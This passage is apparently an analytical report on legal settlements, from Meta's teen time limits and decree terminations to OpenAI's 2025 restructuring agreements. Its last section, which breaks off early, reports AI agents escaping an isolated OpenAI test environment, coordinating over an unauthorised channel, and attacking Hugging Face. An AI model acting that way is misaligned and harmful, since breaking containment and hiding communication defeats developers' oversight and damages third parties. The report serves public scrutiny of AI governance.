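5. If these conditions hold, Meta's own limits tighten and the contingent instalments fall due. Otherwise the states forfeit about $5.0bn, or 29% of the maximum.

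| Term | If Meta acts alone | After industry-wide adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Length of both commitments | Five years | Ten years |
| Meta's payments to the settling states | $12.2bn | $17.2bn |

The new daily limit is less strict than it sounds. A teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram would lose one of them, but one who splits that time equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. The longer night block and the extra five years matter more. Without adoption, the two restrictions that Meta's critics praise most could end in 2031, while lesser terms continue until 2036.

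The contingent money depends on all three named rivals coming under the duties, so any one of them can block it. If each had an even chance of coming under them, independently of the others, the chance of all three doing so would be one in eight, and the money would be worth about $0.6bn on average instead of $5.0bn. At 80% each, the chance would be about half. Their decisions aren't really independent, because each rival has less to lose once the others are bound. But a company that stays out while the rest join can gain teenagers who have used up their time elsewhere. Cooper called the arrangement a prisoner's dilemma and doubted that all three would agree.

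A threat of litigation could change that. Calvert suggests that TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, could each pay about $5.3bn and change their products, or wait for the states to sue. The four states in the Oakland trial sought about $200bn from Meta. If a rival faced the same demand, even a 3% chance of losing the full amount would mean an expected loss of more than $5.3bn. But a court might award far less, and Jain said that the attorneys general had sued Meta because they thought their case against it was the strongest.

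Cooper argued that state legislation was a cheaper route. If one state passed a law imposing the duties on the other platforms, she said, every settling state would receive the contingent money, including the one that passed the law. But Meta says it owes the money only if YouTube and TikTok also match its contingent payment. A law about time limits would not make them do that. If Meta is right, a state that followed Cooper's suggestion would get safer apps, but Meta might never have to pay the $5.0bn.

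Meta has called on TikTok and YouTube to join, which critics dismissed as public relations. The call may still be sincere, because Meta could easily lose more than $0.5bn a year if teenagers moved to TikTok for good. By the Center for Digital Democracy's figures, that amount is about three days of Meta's profit.

### New entrants and chatbots

Lawrence called the settlement a "Trojan horse", partly because it could burden newcomers. An app built around small communities, for example, might not need the same restrictions as one built to hold attention, but it would have to accept them and pay for age checks. The threshold spares most start-ups, so his objection is weaker for a company with 100,000 users. It is strongest when an app has just become big enough to compete with Instagram. At that point, the states could lose about $0.5bn a year unless the newcomer accepts the terms.

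The market-share adjustment in the tobacco settlement gave states a similar interest. The Meta judgment is better designed in one respect, because the states gain only if the rivals accept rules meant to protect children. But in both cases the established company chose many of the terms its future competitors would face.

The definition of a new entrant excludes AI chatbots. A chatbot service with no time limit, night block or age checks could therefore attract millions of teenagers without counting against industry-wide adoption. Cooper noted that the settlement also leaves out Meta's own chatbots. The states' 2023 suit was over social media feeds, which explains the gap, but the judgment could run until 2036. The states' later lawsuits against OpenAI concern chatbots.

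### Two parity clauses

The judgment lets each side benefit from certain later deals, but not on equal terms.

If Meta signs another settlement with stricter time limits before trial and within 24 months, the settling states get those limits too. Stricter limits that a court imposes do not count. Meta can claim easier terms whenever a settling state gives them to one of the named rivals.

Suppose a state wants to settle with Snap, which will accept a limit of three hours but not two. The state might otherwise take three hours as better than nothing, but the parity clause could let Meta ask for three hours as well. The state would then have weakened the limit on the larger platform to gain one on the smaller, so it will probably refuse. The clause helps the state bargain, because Snap knows the state has a strong reason to reject a softer deal, but it also means that some useful settlements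 won't happen.

The states' clause makes Meta less willing to compromise with anyone who held out. Florida rejected the August deal. If Florida demands a one-hour limit before trial, Meta has to consider the cost of giving the same limit to the settling states, which together have more than ten times Florida's population. Meta would do better to offer Florida money, wait until the 24 months are over, or go to trial.

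The clauses make the terms easier to relax than to tighten. If a Florida court found in 2027 that two hours a day was unsafe, teenagers in the settling states would still have the two-hour limit unless Meta or a legislature changed it. A company is unlikely to agree to apply every future court loss nationwide, and the states that signed did get some protection in case a holdout got better terms.

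### No precedent, but a model

The judgment provides that it does not create a precedent or set a standard of care, the level of caution the law expects of a reasonable company. These clauses protect Meta against claims that any platform without a night block is careless. Yet on the day of the settlement, Meta called the terms a "new industry standard" and urged its rivals to adopt them.

Clauses like these can limit what lawyers argue from the document, but not what people learn from seeing the settlement in practice. Lawrence told Hendrix that the settlement would help other plaintiffs in three ways. First, companies often tell judges that a safety measure is impossible, which is harder to argue when Meta does it every night. Second, they argue that restrictions on one company will distort competition. A New Mexico judge had accepted a version of that argument in a case against Meta, but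 Meta has now asked for restrictions on its whole industry. Third, a settlement of this size changes how judges and juries see such cases.

Lawrence also expected Meta to use the settlement to defend itself against lawsuits filed five or ten years later, by saying it had met its duties under the judgment. He did not think this would be a legal defence, but it could persuade a court to treat the agreed minimum as enough. Five years of clean audit reports would help Meta make the argument, even if the auditor had never measured harm.

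The feasibility prediction is more dependable because it rests on a fact that no settlement clause can change, whereas the shield depends on how well the terms work. Meta will deserve some credit if teenagers' sleep improves, but plaintiffs can cite the failure if it does not.

Companies outside social media may also take notice. Jain thought it was no coincidence that Google and OpenAI had both promoted products for teenagers and students in the preceding weeks, using similar language about safety and age. Because those promotions came before the settlement, they are weak evidence of its influence, but they fit her claim that the litigation as a whole has influenced AI companies.

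### Could the states have got more?

Jain criticised many of the terms but thought the attorneys general had won more than any legislature could have. Platforms have challenged state laws on children's online safety under the First Amendment, arguing that features such as recommendation algorithms are speech and that a duty to publish safety information forces them to speak. A company that consents to a decree gives up the chance to make those arguments against it. Under the rule from the Cleveland firefighters' case, such a decree can require more than a court could order.

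Lawrence agreed that this might have been the best deal available. The states also faced Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. They had avoided it by suing over the design of the apps, but the Supreme Court had not approved that approach. If the Court had ruled for Meta, it could have ended every similar case. Lawrence was less sure that the states had got much in return for settling. He thought the time limits would probably have survived a legal challenge anyway because they do not depend on what a post contains. On content, where the legal risk was greatest, Meta mainly promised to keep doing what it already did.

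If Lawrence is right about time limits, a legislature could have imposed them on every platform at once, and the settlement's main achievement was speed. If Jain is right, the states could not have obtained the limits without a settlement, but this one binds only Meta because its rivals have not consented to anything. A state that tried to reach those rivals by passing a law, as Cooper proposed, would face the same First Amendment challenges that the settlement avoided.

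Other critics objected to setting policy through a settlement. Calvert reports complaints that the settlement amounts to regulatory capture through litigation and that the government could never have enacted some of its terms. He calls the settlement a ten-year experiment. An article in Prospect calls making policy by private bargain arguably undemocratic, even when the result is good, but blames companies' power to block legislation for leaving states with few alternatives. Most of the attorneys general were elected, which partly answers the objection, but nobody voted on the terms that would apply to TikTok.

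Several supporters wanted the settlement to lead to a statute. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the night block as the strongest restriction Meta had yet accepted, then asked Congress to vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which had stalled after leaving committee in March 2026. Lawrence worried that the industry would use the settlement to steer any such law towards self-regulation.

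### New Mexico and Florida

New Mexico took Meta to trial alone, so its case shows what a court can impose. In the first phase, in March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375m, or $5,000 per violation. In the second, in August, a judge ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a harm to the community comparable to pollution, and added $567m to reduce it. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the $942m total comes with five years of supervised reform.

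New Mexico's award is worth roughly $450 for each of its 2.1 million or so residents. California, with about 39 million, will receive about $39 per resident over ten years, or $56 if the contingent money arrives. At New Mexico's rate, California would have won about $17.5bn, more than the maximum for all the settling states together. Ignoring legal costs and delay, a one-in-eight chance of winning at that rate would have been worth as much to California as the settlement. California settled, so it either thought its chances after appeals were worse than that or put a high value on getting the conduct terms at once.

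The comparison makes trials look somewhat better than they are. New Mexico's case was one success in a small state, an appeals court could still reduce the award, and the judge refused to order changes to the structure of Meta's business. In Los Angeles, a jury awarded $6m to an individual who sued Meta and YouTube. That award doesn't indicate what a state would win, but it does show how widely results vary.

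New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the national settlement lacked two protections his state had won: a ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between AI chatbots and minors, and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the settlement real progress. The Wisconsin Department of Justice claimed that the settlement's changes went further than anything a court had ordered. Both may be right, since New Mexico won stronger protections on chatbots and private messages, and the settlement covers many more features in many more states.

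The gap is widest on Cambridge Analytica, where the settling states accepted $459m between them shortly before New Mexico alone won its $25bn award.

Florida chose to keep its claims. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payments "peanuts" and said the state would see Meta at trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida AG Rejects Meta Settlement but Takes $1.2M From Deloitte Over DEI* (2026). At the end of August, Florida and New Mexico were the only states without a deal, WPTV's *Florida now the sole state to reject share* reported.

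EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement did not release the claims of families and school districts, thousands of whom are still suing. Meta, Snap, YouTube and TikTok have already settled with the Kentucky school district whose case was due for trial first. The next trial is set for February 2027, also before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. If the companies don't settle that case before a verdict, an appeals court could finally decide whether the design of a social media app can be challenged with the claims that the states settled.

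## How settlements are cancelled, expire or lose force

Meta's time limits for teenagers could end in 2031 because the states and the company wrote that date into their judgment. Other settlement terms end early when officials change their minds, a company pays for release, or the company fails. Such endings are not rare, so signing a settlement is not enough to lock in its terms.

### End dates

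Most antitrust decrees that the Justice Department negotiated before 1979 had no end date. Since then it has generally limited them to ten years. The FTC adopted a 20-year limit for its orders in 1995, but the 20 years start over if the government sues over an alleged breach. An order from 2015 would normally end in 2035, for example, but a lawsuit in 2030 would extend it to 2050.

An end date frees a company from duties that no longer make sense, but the drafters have to guess how long the useful duties will take to work. The repeated extensions of the 2002 Microsoft judgment showed this difficulty.

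### A change of policy: Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing service that could draft reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused it of giving users the means to deceive consumers, and of acting unfairly by offering a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC made the order final that December, over the dissents of commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

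Ferguson became chairman when the administration changed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners left, voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside.

They gave two grounds in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. The first was that the complaint had not described a violation. The FTC and the courts have held suppliers responsible for their customers' deception in three situations:

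- The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The 2024 complaint noted that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any misuse. The commissioners also found no facts in it showing that the tool was likely to cause substantial harm, or that any harm would outweigh benefits such as giving an honest customer a first draft to edit.

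The second ground was that the order burdened AI innovation. This ground depended on the first, because the commissioners reasoned that an order with no underlying violation could not protect anyone, which made the burden undue. They did not decide whether a burden on AI could justify cancelling an order based on a sound complaint.

Among the FTC's other AI orders, the most at risk of being cancelled are probably those issued against toolmakers for what their customers might do. The commissioners cited with approval a January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the agency is still trying to tighten its order against Meta.

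No one had to argue for keeping the order. The FTC normally has to notify a company of proposed changes and give it 30 days to answer, but Rytr consented and waived that right. Consumers who might be misled by fake reviews had no formal role. The FTC took opposite positions on the same facts within fifteen months, and no judge examined either one because Rytr contested neither. This supports Hurwitz's objection that nothing binds the FTC to its own legal theories.

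The reversal still has some merit, since the complaint identified no published fake reviews. The reversal also did limited damage, because a separate 2024 FTC rule bans writing, selling or buying fake reviews, including AI-generated ones.

The Rytr order would normally have run until 2044, but by December 2025 neither signatory would have chosen it again. It was never locked in, because neither lost anything by leaving it.

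### Payment for release: TikTok

The Justice Department and TikTok also agreed to end a consent decree, but they needed a judge's permission. In 2019, the video app Musical.ly paid $5.7m to settle charges that it had collected personal information from children under 13 without their parents' consent. ByteDance, a Chinese company, had already bought Musical.ly and merged it into TikTok. The decree permanently banned violations of the children's privacy law, COPPA, and required the company to create compliance records for ten years. It also let the government demand reports and documents, and it bound the company's "successors and assigns" (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ's $100m bid to lift TikTok child privacy order faces rejection*).

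In 2024 the government sued ByteDance and TikTok, alleging that they had knowingly let millions of children under 13 use the app and had begun breaking the 2019 decree shortly after it took effect. The parties settled for $400m on 21 August 2026. TikTok would pay $300m immediately and the other $100m only if a court vacated the 2019 decree. The same day, with TikTok's consent, the government asked for the decree to be vacated.

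PPC Land (2026) describes the government's legal arguments. Its lawyers first asked the court to use a lenient test, under which a judge should approve an unopposed government request unless the result would be unfair, inadequate or unreasonable. If the court rejected that test, they argued, the request still met the stricter test for changed circumstances, which resembles the *Rufo* test. They also relied on a catch-all rule for exceptional cases and argued that judges should not second-guess the executive branch's enforcement priorities.

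The main change the lawyers cited was TikTok's new ownership. Under a 2024 law that forced ByteDance to sell control or face a ban, an American-controlled joint venture took over the US business in January 2026, leaving ByteDance with 19.9%. The lawyers described the joint venture as a successor to Musical.ly "thrice removed". They also filed a sworn statement from a TikTok employee about the app's age checks and the hundreds of staff who look for underage users.

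Neither argument is strong. Drafters include successor clauses so that a company's duties survive a sale. In the statement, the employee described what the company does to find children, but did not estimate how many remain on the app or how often TikTok bans the wrong person.

Without the decree, COPPA and its civil penalties would still apply to TikTok, but the supervision and the threat of contempt would end. The record-keeping period has about two and a half years left, so if the $100m only bought relief from the paperwork, TikTok would be paying roughly $40m a year, which seems far too much. The company probably cared more about ending the ban and the court's oversight, which have no end date. However, ComplexDiscovery's *DOJ ties a quarter of TikTok's $400 million* (2026) cautions that the public documents do not show how the parties valued each part of the deal.

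The advocacy group Fairplay called the agreement a "sweetheart deal" that relieved TikTok of monitoring without imposing any new duties. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Justice Department says the negotiations produced better age controls and more tools for parents. Both accounts can be true, since TikTok may have improved its app without promising a court that it would keep the improvements.

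The payment also gave the government a financial interest in ending the decree. In the motion, its lawyers mentioned "a substantial payment" but not that a quarter of the money depended on the judge's decision. Sources had told ABC News in May that the administration might spend the settlement on projects in Washington, including a triumphal arch. Whatever the money is for, officials may be tempted to sell release from a predecessor's decree when the buyer values release more than they value the decree, and the people it protects, in this case children, are not party to the sale.

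The case went to Judge George Wu, who was already hearing the 2024 lawsuit. In a tentative ruling on 18 September, he said he would deny the motion without prejudice, so the government could try again. He wrote that without more detail he "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy" (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that at the hearing three days later he said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department had asked.

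Wu was ruling on a motion about the 2019 decree, and under the announced terms the first $300m of the $400m settlement did not depend on that motion. MediaPost nonetheless described the ruling as a rejection of the whole settlement. Unless the government returns with better evidence, the record-keeping duties will run until March 2029 and the ban will stay in force after that.

If the 2019 settlement had been an FTC consent order, the commissioners could have cancelled it by vote, as they did with Rytr.

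### Clearing out old antitrust decrees

Judges have been more willing to end decrees that seem obsolete. In April 2018 the Justice Department announced a review of nearly 1,300 old antitrust judgments, most of them without an end date. It looked for cases where the companies no longer existed, the terms only repeated the law, or the market had changed drastically. It invited public comment on each proposed termination before asking the courts to approve it. Courts have since ended hundreds of these judgments, mostly without opposition.

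The Paramount decrees were the best-known. In 1938 the government sued eight film companies over their control of cinemas, and in 1948 the Supreme Court largely upheld its case in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*. The decrees that followed required the largest studios to separate from their cinema chains and banned practices such as block booking, in which a studio makes a cinema take several films to get the one it wants.

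Cinema owners told the department that without the ban, studios could fill their screens with weak films. Judge Analisa Torres nevertheless ended the decrees in August 2020. She accepted that multiplexes and streaming had transformed the industry and that antitrust law would still apply. She kept the bans on block booking and on licensing films to whole cinema chains at once for two more years, so that cinemas could adjust.

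By 2019, the decrees also did not cover the country's largest film distributor, Disney, which had been too small to sue in 1938 and never signed one. A decree becomes harder to defend as other companies overtake the ones it binds.

The law behind the Paramount decrees survived their termination, so a cinema owner can still sue a studio and cite the 1948 ruling. Rytr's settlement produced no comparable ruling, so after the FTC cancelled the order, only the agency's new opinion of its original complaint remained.

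The music-licensing decrees of 1941 survived the same period of review. They govern ASCAP and BMI, which collect fees for songwriters and publishers when businesses play their music in public. Both must license their whole catalogue to any broadcaster, bar or other business that asks. Under later amendments, a federal judge in New York sets the fee if the two sides cannot agree.

The Justice Department examined the ASCAP and BMI decrees between 2014 and 2016 and again from 2019, and closed the second review in January 2021 without asking the court to change them. ASCAP and BMI wanted looser terms. Broadcasters, restaurants and streaming services defended the decrees because their businesses relied on the licences. In 2018, Congress had required the department to report to it before seeking to end either decree.

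Businesses that buy music licences have political influence and, unlike most outsiders to a decree, can also ask the court to set a reasonable fee. Cinema owners had no similar procedure under the Paramount decrees and could only comment on the proposal to end them.

The government could not reinterpret the music decrees on its own either. In 2016 the Justice Department concluded that a licence had to cover a whole song, even if ASCAP or BMI represented only some of its writers. BMI challenged this reading in court. A judge ruled against the department, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in 2017.

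Among these cases, lock-in is clearest in the music decrees. Some large publishers wanted to withdraw only their online rights so that they could negotiate higher fees directly with services like Pandora. Judges ruled in 2013 that the decrees did not allow this, so a publisher had to leave its songs available to every kind of user or withdraw them altogether. A bargain made in the age of radio thus limited what songwriters could charge for streaming, though this may have been good for listeners and streaming services.

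### Company failure: Character.AI

Character.AI's limits on minors had much weaker legal support because no public decree required them. The company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, after several families, including Megan Garcia's, had sued it and while several states were investigating it.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its business. Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states set out nine conditions for a sale, but Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found none of them in the 48-page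 contract form the company gave bidders.

In November Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10m for its app and user data from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day. The judge allowed the auction on condition that Character.AI disclose who was behind the bidder. It named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, which they said covered private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

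Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32m, including $24.7m in cash. Disney will pay $20m for a permanent licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer. The judge must still approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

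The states' pressure probably helped get the children's accounts excluded, although the company has not said so. But a teenager who registered as an adult may still have their chats transferred. The exclusion also covers only existing accounts, so it does not stop the new owner from letting new teenage users have the conversations that Character.AI had ended. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but this is another voluntary promise.

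The states could still ask the judge to write limits on minors into the order approving the sale, which would make them enforceable. A consent decree that already bound successors would have put the states in a stronger position, but it might not have worked either. Bankruptcy judges can approve a sale free of many claims against the seller, and a buyer might argue that those claims included the decree's duties.

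### Which features protected the terms

| Terms | Who could end them | Who else relied on them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr order, 2024 | The FTC, with Rytr's consent | Consumers, with no formal role | Cancelled after a year |
| TikTok decree, 2019 | A judge | Parents and children, with no formal role | Still in force |
| Paramount decrees, from 1948 | A judge | Cinema owners, who could comment | Ended in 2020, with two terms phased out by 2022 |
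| Music decrees, 1941 | A judge | Music users, who can ask the court to set fees | Still in force |
| Character.AI's limits on minors, 2025 | The company or its buyer | Parents and children; attorneys general objected in the bankruptcy | Depends on the buyer and the sale order |

Whether a court had entered the settlement made the most visible difference to how it could be ended. The FTC and Rytr needed only to agree with each other, while the Justice Department and TikTok had to convince a judge with no stake in the deal. But a judge can do little more than ask for good reasons, which the department had for ending the Paramount decrees and may yet find for TikTok.

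Having several enforcers protects a settlement's terms if one of them changes its mind. Several states, for example, got the Microsoft judgment extended without the Justice Department's support. Only the federal government could enforce the TikTok decree, so when the government wanted to end the decree, no one else had a right to object. Having several enforcers helps less if they all want the same thing, as the tobacco states did when they asked a court to reduce Philip Morris's bond.

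Private beneficiaries protect terms best when they have money at stake and can go to court. Music users meet both conditions, while parents under a typical children's privacy order meet neither, which is one reason advocacy groups had to respond to the TikTok deal with press statements. The right to go to court probably explains only part of why the music decrees have lasted. They may also have survived because thousands of businesses use the licences every day and ending them would be disruptive.

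Successor clauses help only if the duties are already binding. TikTok's new owners inherited the 2019 decree and have to argue for release from it, whereas in Character.AI's bankruptcy the states had to ask for protections from scratch.

These features protect bad terms as well as good ones. If an early settlement with an AI company set a weak safety standard, court entry and businesses' reliance on the standard would make it harder to replace. Judge Torres's two-year phase-out is a useful model for such cases because it gave cinema owners time to adjust without letting them keep the old terms indefinitely.

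## What the agreements with AI companies fix so far

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise in return for promises about who would control the company and how it would make safety decisions. Most other agreements between governments and AI companies cover a single product or kind of data.

### How two states got a say in OpenAI's structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a commercial subsidiary that capped investors' profits. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, anything above 100 times the value of their stake would have gone to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new company run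 the business while the nonprofit turned to charity in health care, education and science.

State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect their assets. In Delaware the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California therefore did not have to show that OpenAI had harmed anyone. A lawsuit from either could have delayed the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to negotiate.

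In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns). The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day.

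*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, counts 20 concessions and compares the result with what came before.

| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's first proposal | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond its votes as a shareholder | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety decisions |
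| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The coalition thought the outcome was much better than the first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Both judgments are reasonable, because the states recovered part of the control that the nonprofit had previously held in full.

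### Who appoints the directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares in OpenAI Group, called Class N. While it keeps them, the memorandum signed by the California Attorney General's Office (2025) guarantees it the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a non-exclusive power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

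That vote is hard to win at present. If every share is voted and the Foundation opposes the dismissal with its 26%, the other shareholders need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90% of their shares. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, they would need about 78%. Even if shareholders dismiss a director, the Foundation appoints the replacement.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The power to appoint directors means little if the people who hold it are appointing themselves. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

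The agreements deal with this overlap in three modest ways. OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the Foundation's board. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, although its board decides who qualifies.

### The rule that directors weigh only the mission

OpenAI Group's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests on most questions, but the company's charter must require them to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". The same rule applies to members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

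Suppose releasing a model now would earn OpenAI $2bn over the next three months, while spending those months on more testing would cut the risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An ordinary board could weigh the $2bn against the lower risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the money's value to shareholders. They could still release the model at once if they thought people would benefit from having it sooner, for instance because it finds software flaws before criminals do. A director could also argue that the revenue pays for research that serves the mission.

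The rule therefore bars directors from taking a risk for one particular reason but does not limit the risk itself. Enforcing it would require proof of the directors' motives, and directors can usually offer a reason based on the mission.

The memorandum does not define a safety and security issue, and the coalition regretted that the rule does not expressly cover matters such as lobbying. It is also unclear whether the mission mentions safety. Fortune (2026) traced changes to OpenAI's mission statement and quoted a scholar, Ebrahim, who thought it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety without an explicit reference to it. Delaware's summary, however, describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. If the question reached a court, a judge might have to decide which description was right.

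### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, initially Kolter, may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all of that board's meetings and must receive the same information as its members. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

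OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, in line with practice before the restructuring. That practice dates from a Foundation board resolution of September 2024, so the states preserved a committee that OpenAI had designed for itself a year earlier. OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract, so the public cannot check what the committee may do. California can, because it was to receive the contract and any important changes to it.

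The memorandum expressly covers halting releases but not halting training. The committee can probably stop training too, since it oversees "model development" and can demand other measures to reduce risk, but OpenAI could dispute that reading.

OpenAI also sets the risk thresholds, which are part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. The states did not fix that policy in the agreements or decide how strict the thresholds should be, but they made sure that somebody could overrule the thresholds.

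### Notice, meetings and enforcement

California's memorandum gives the attorney general several ways to watch the company:

- Senior managers of OpenAI Group must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
- OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, a cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
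- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

The 21 days do not start until the Foundation has supplied all the important facts. But the attorney general has no veto, so if he objected, he would have those 21 days to persuade a court to intervene.

The memorandum records an agreement, and both sides accept the San Francisco Superior Court's authority to settle disputes over it, so it reads much more like a contract than many memoranda do. But it sets no penalties, and because no judge entered it as an order, a breach is not contempt. California would have to sue and win before a court could enforce the terms. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both states made their consent depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and kept the right to go to court.

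A state's strongest threat is to withdraw its consent and challenge the restructuring itself. Each new investment, such as the $122bn OpenAI raised in March 2026, weakens that threat, because a judge asked to undo the new structure would have to consider the investors who had relied on it. This makes the restructuring harder to reverse and the agreement harder to enforce.

In exchange, the states gave up less than the Meta settlement required of them. Bonta promised not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI's information was accurate and nothing important changed. He did not release claims over OpenAI's products or conduct, and the memorandum reserves all his other rights.

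### How the terms can change or end

California's memorandum has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. But the two can end it together without a judge, a public comment period or a stated reason, much as the FTC and Rytr did with their order. A later attorney general who cared less about AI safety could end it with only OpenAI's agreement.

OpenAI may also be able to end the most important part of the agreement by itself. The Foundation has power over OpenAI Group's directors only while it holds the Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The Foundation would presumably have to give 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control. Its directors would also have to show that the decision served the mission. The attorney general could sue them if it did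 not, but he could not simply refuse to allow it.

### The first year: two accounts

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) graded OpenAI on all 20 commitments. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and partly kept a sixth, on protecting teenagers and others. It presumed OpenAI was complying with eight more because nothing public suggested a breach. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three and was unsure about one. The other two were not yet due.

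The doubtful commitments matter most. The coalition questioned whether OpenAI was putting its mission first on safety. OpenAI Group has to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, but the coalition found no public sign that the Foundation had staff to help the committee's part-time members oversee the business. It also reported that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

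The coalition had campaigned against the restructuring and could check little, as the eight presumed grades show. But it did report evidence in OpenAI's favour. Kolter testified in May, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. This is the best evidence that the power to halt releases is real. Kolter did not explain the reasons for the delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee caught serious dangers or asked for routine extra work.

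OpenAI says its talks with the states produced the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. On 9 September, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would become its second Foundation-only director and join the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since founded a research nonprofit and evaluated AI models for the US government. He can observe OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

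The appointment came about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published around the first anniversary, calls it the bare minimum and notes that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are now not also on OpenAI Group's board. That criticism is fair when applied to the Foundation's general control over OpenAI Group, but it is weaker on safety, because both of those directors sit on the committee that can halt a release.

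### The Hugging Face attack

The hardest test of the agreements involved models OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and code. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events mainly from reports by OpenAI and outside investigators. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 took part in the attack.

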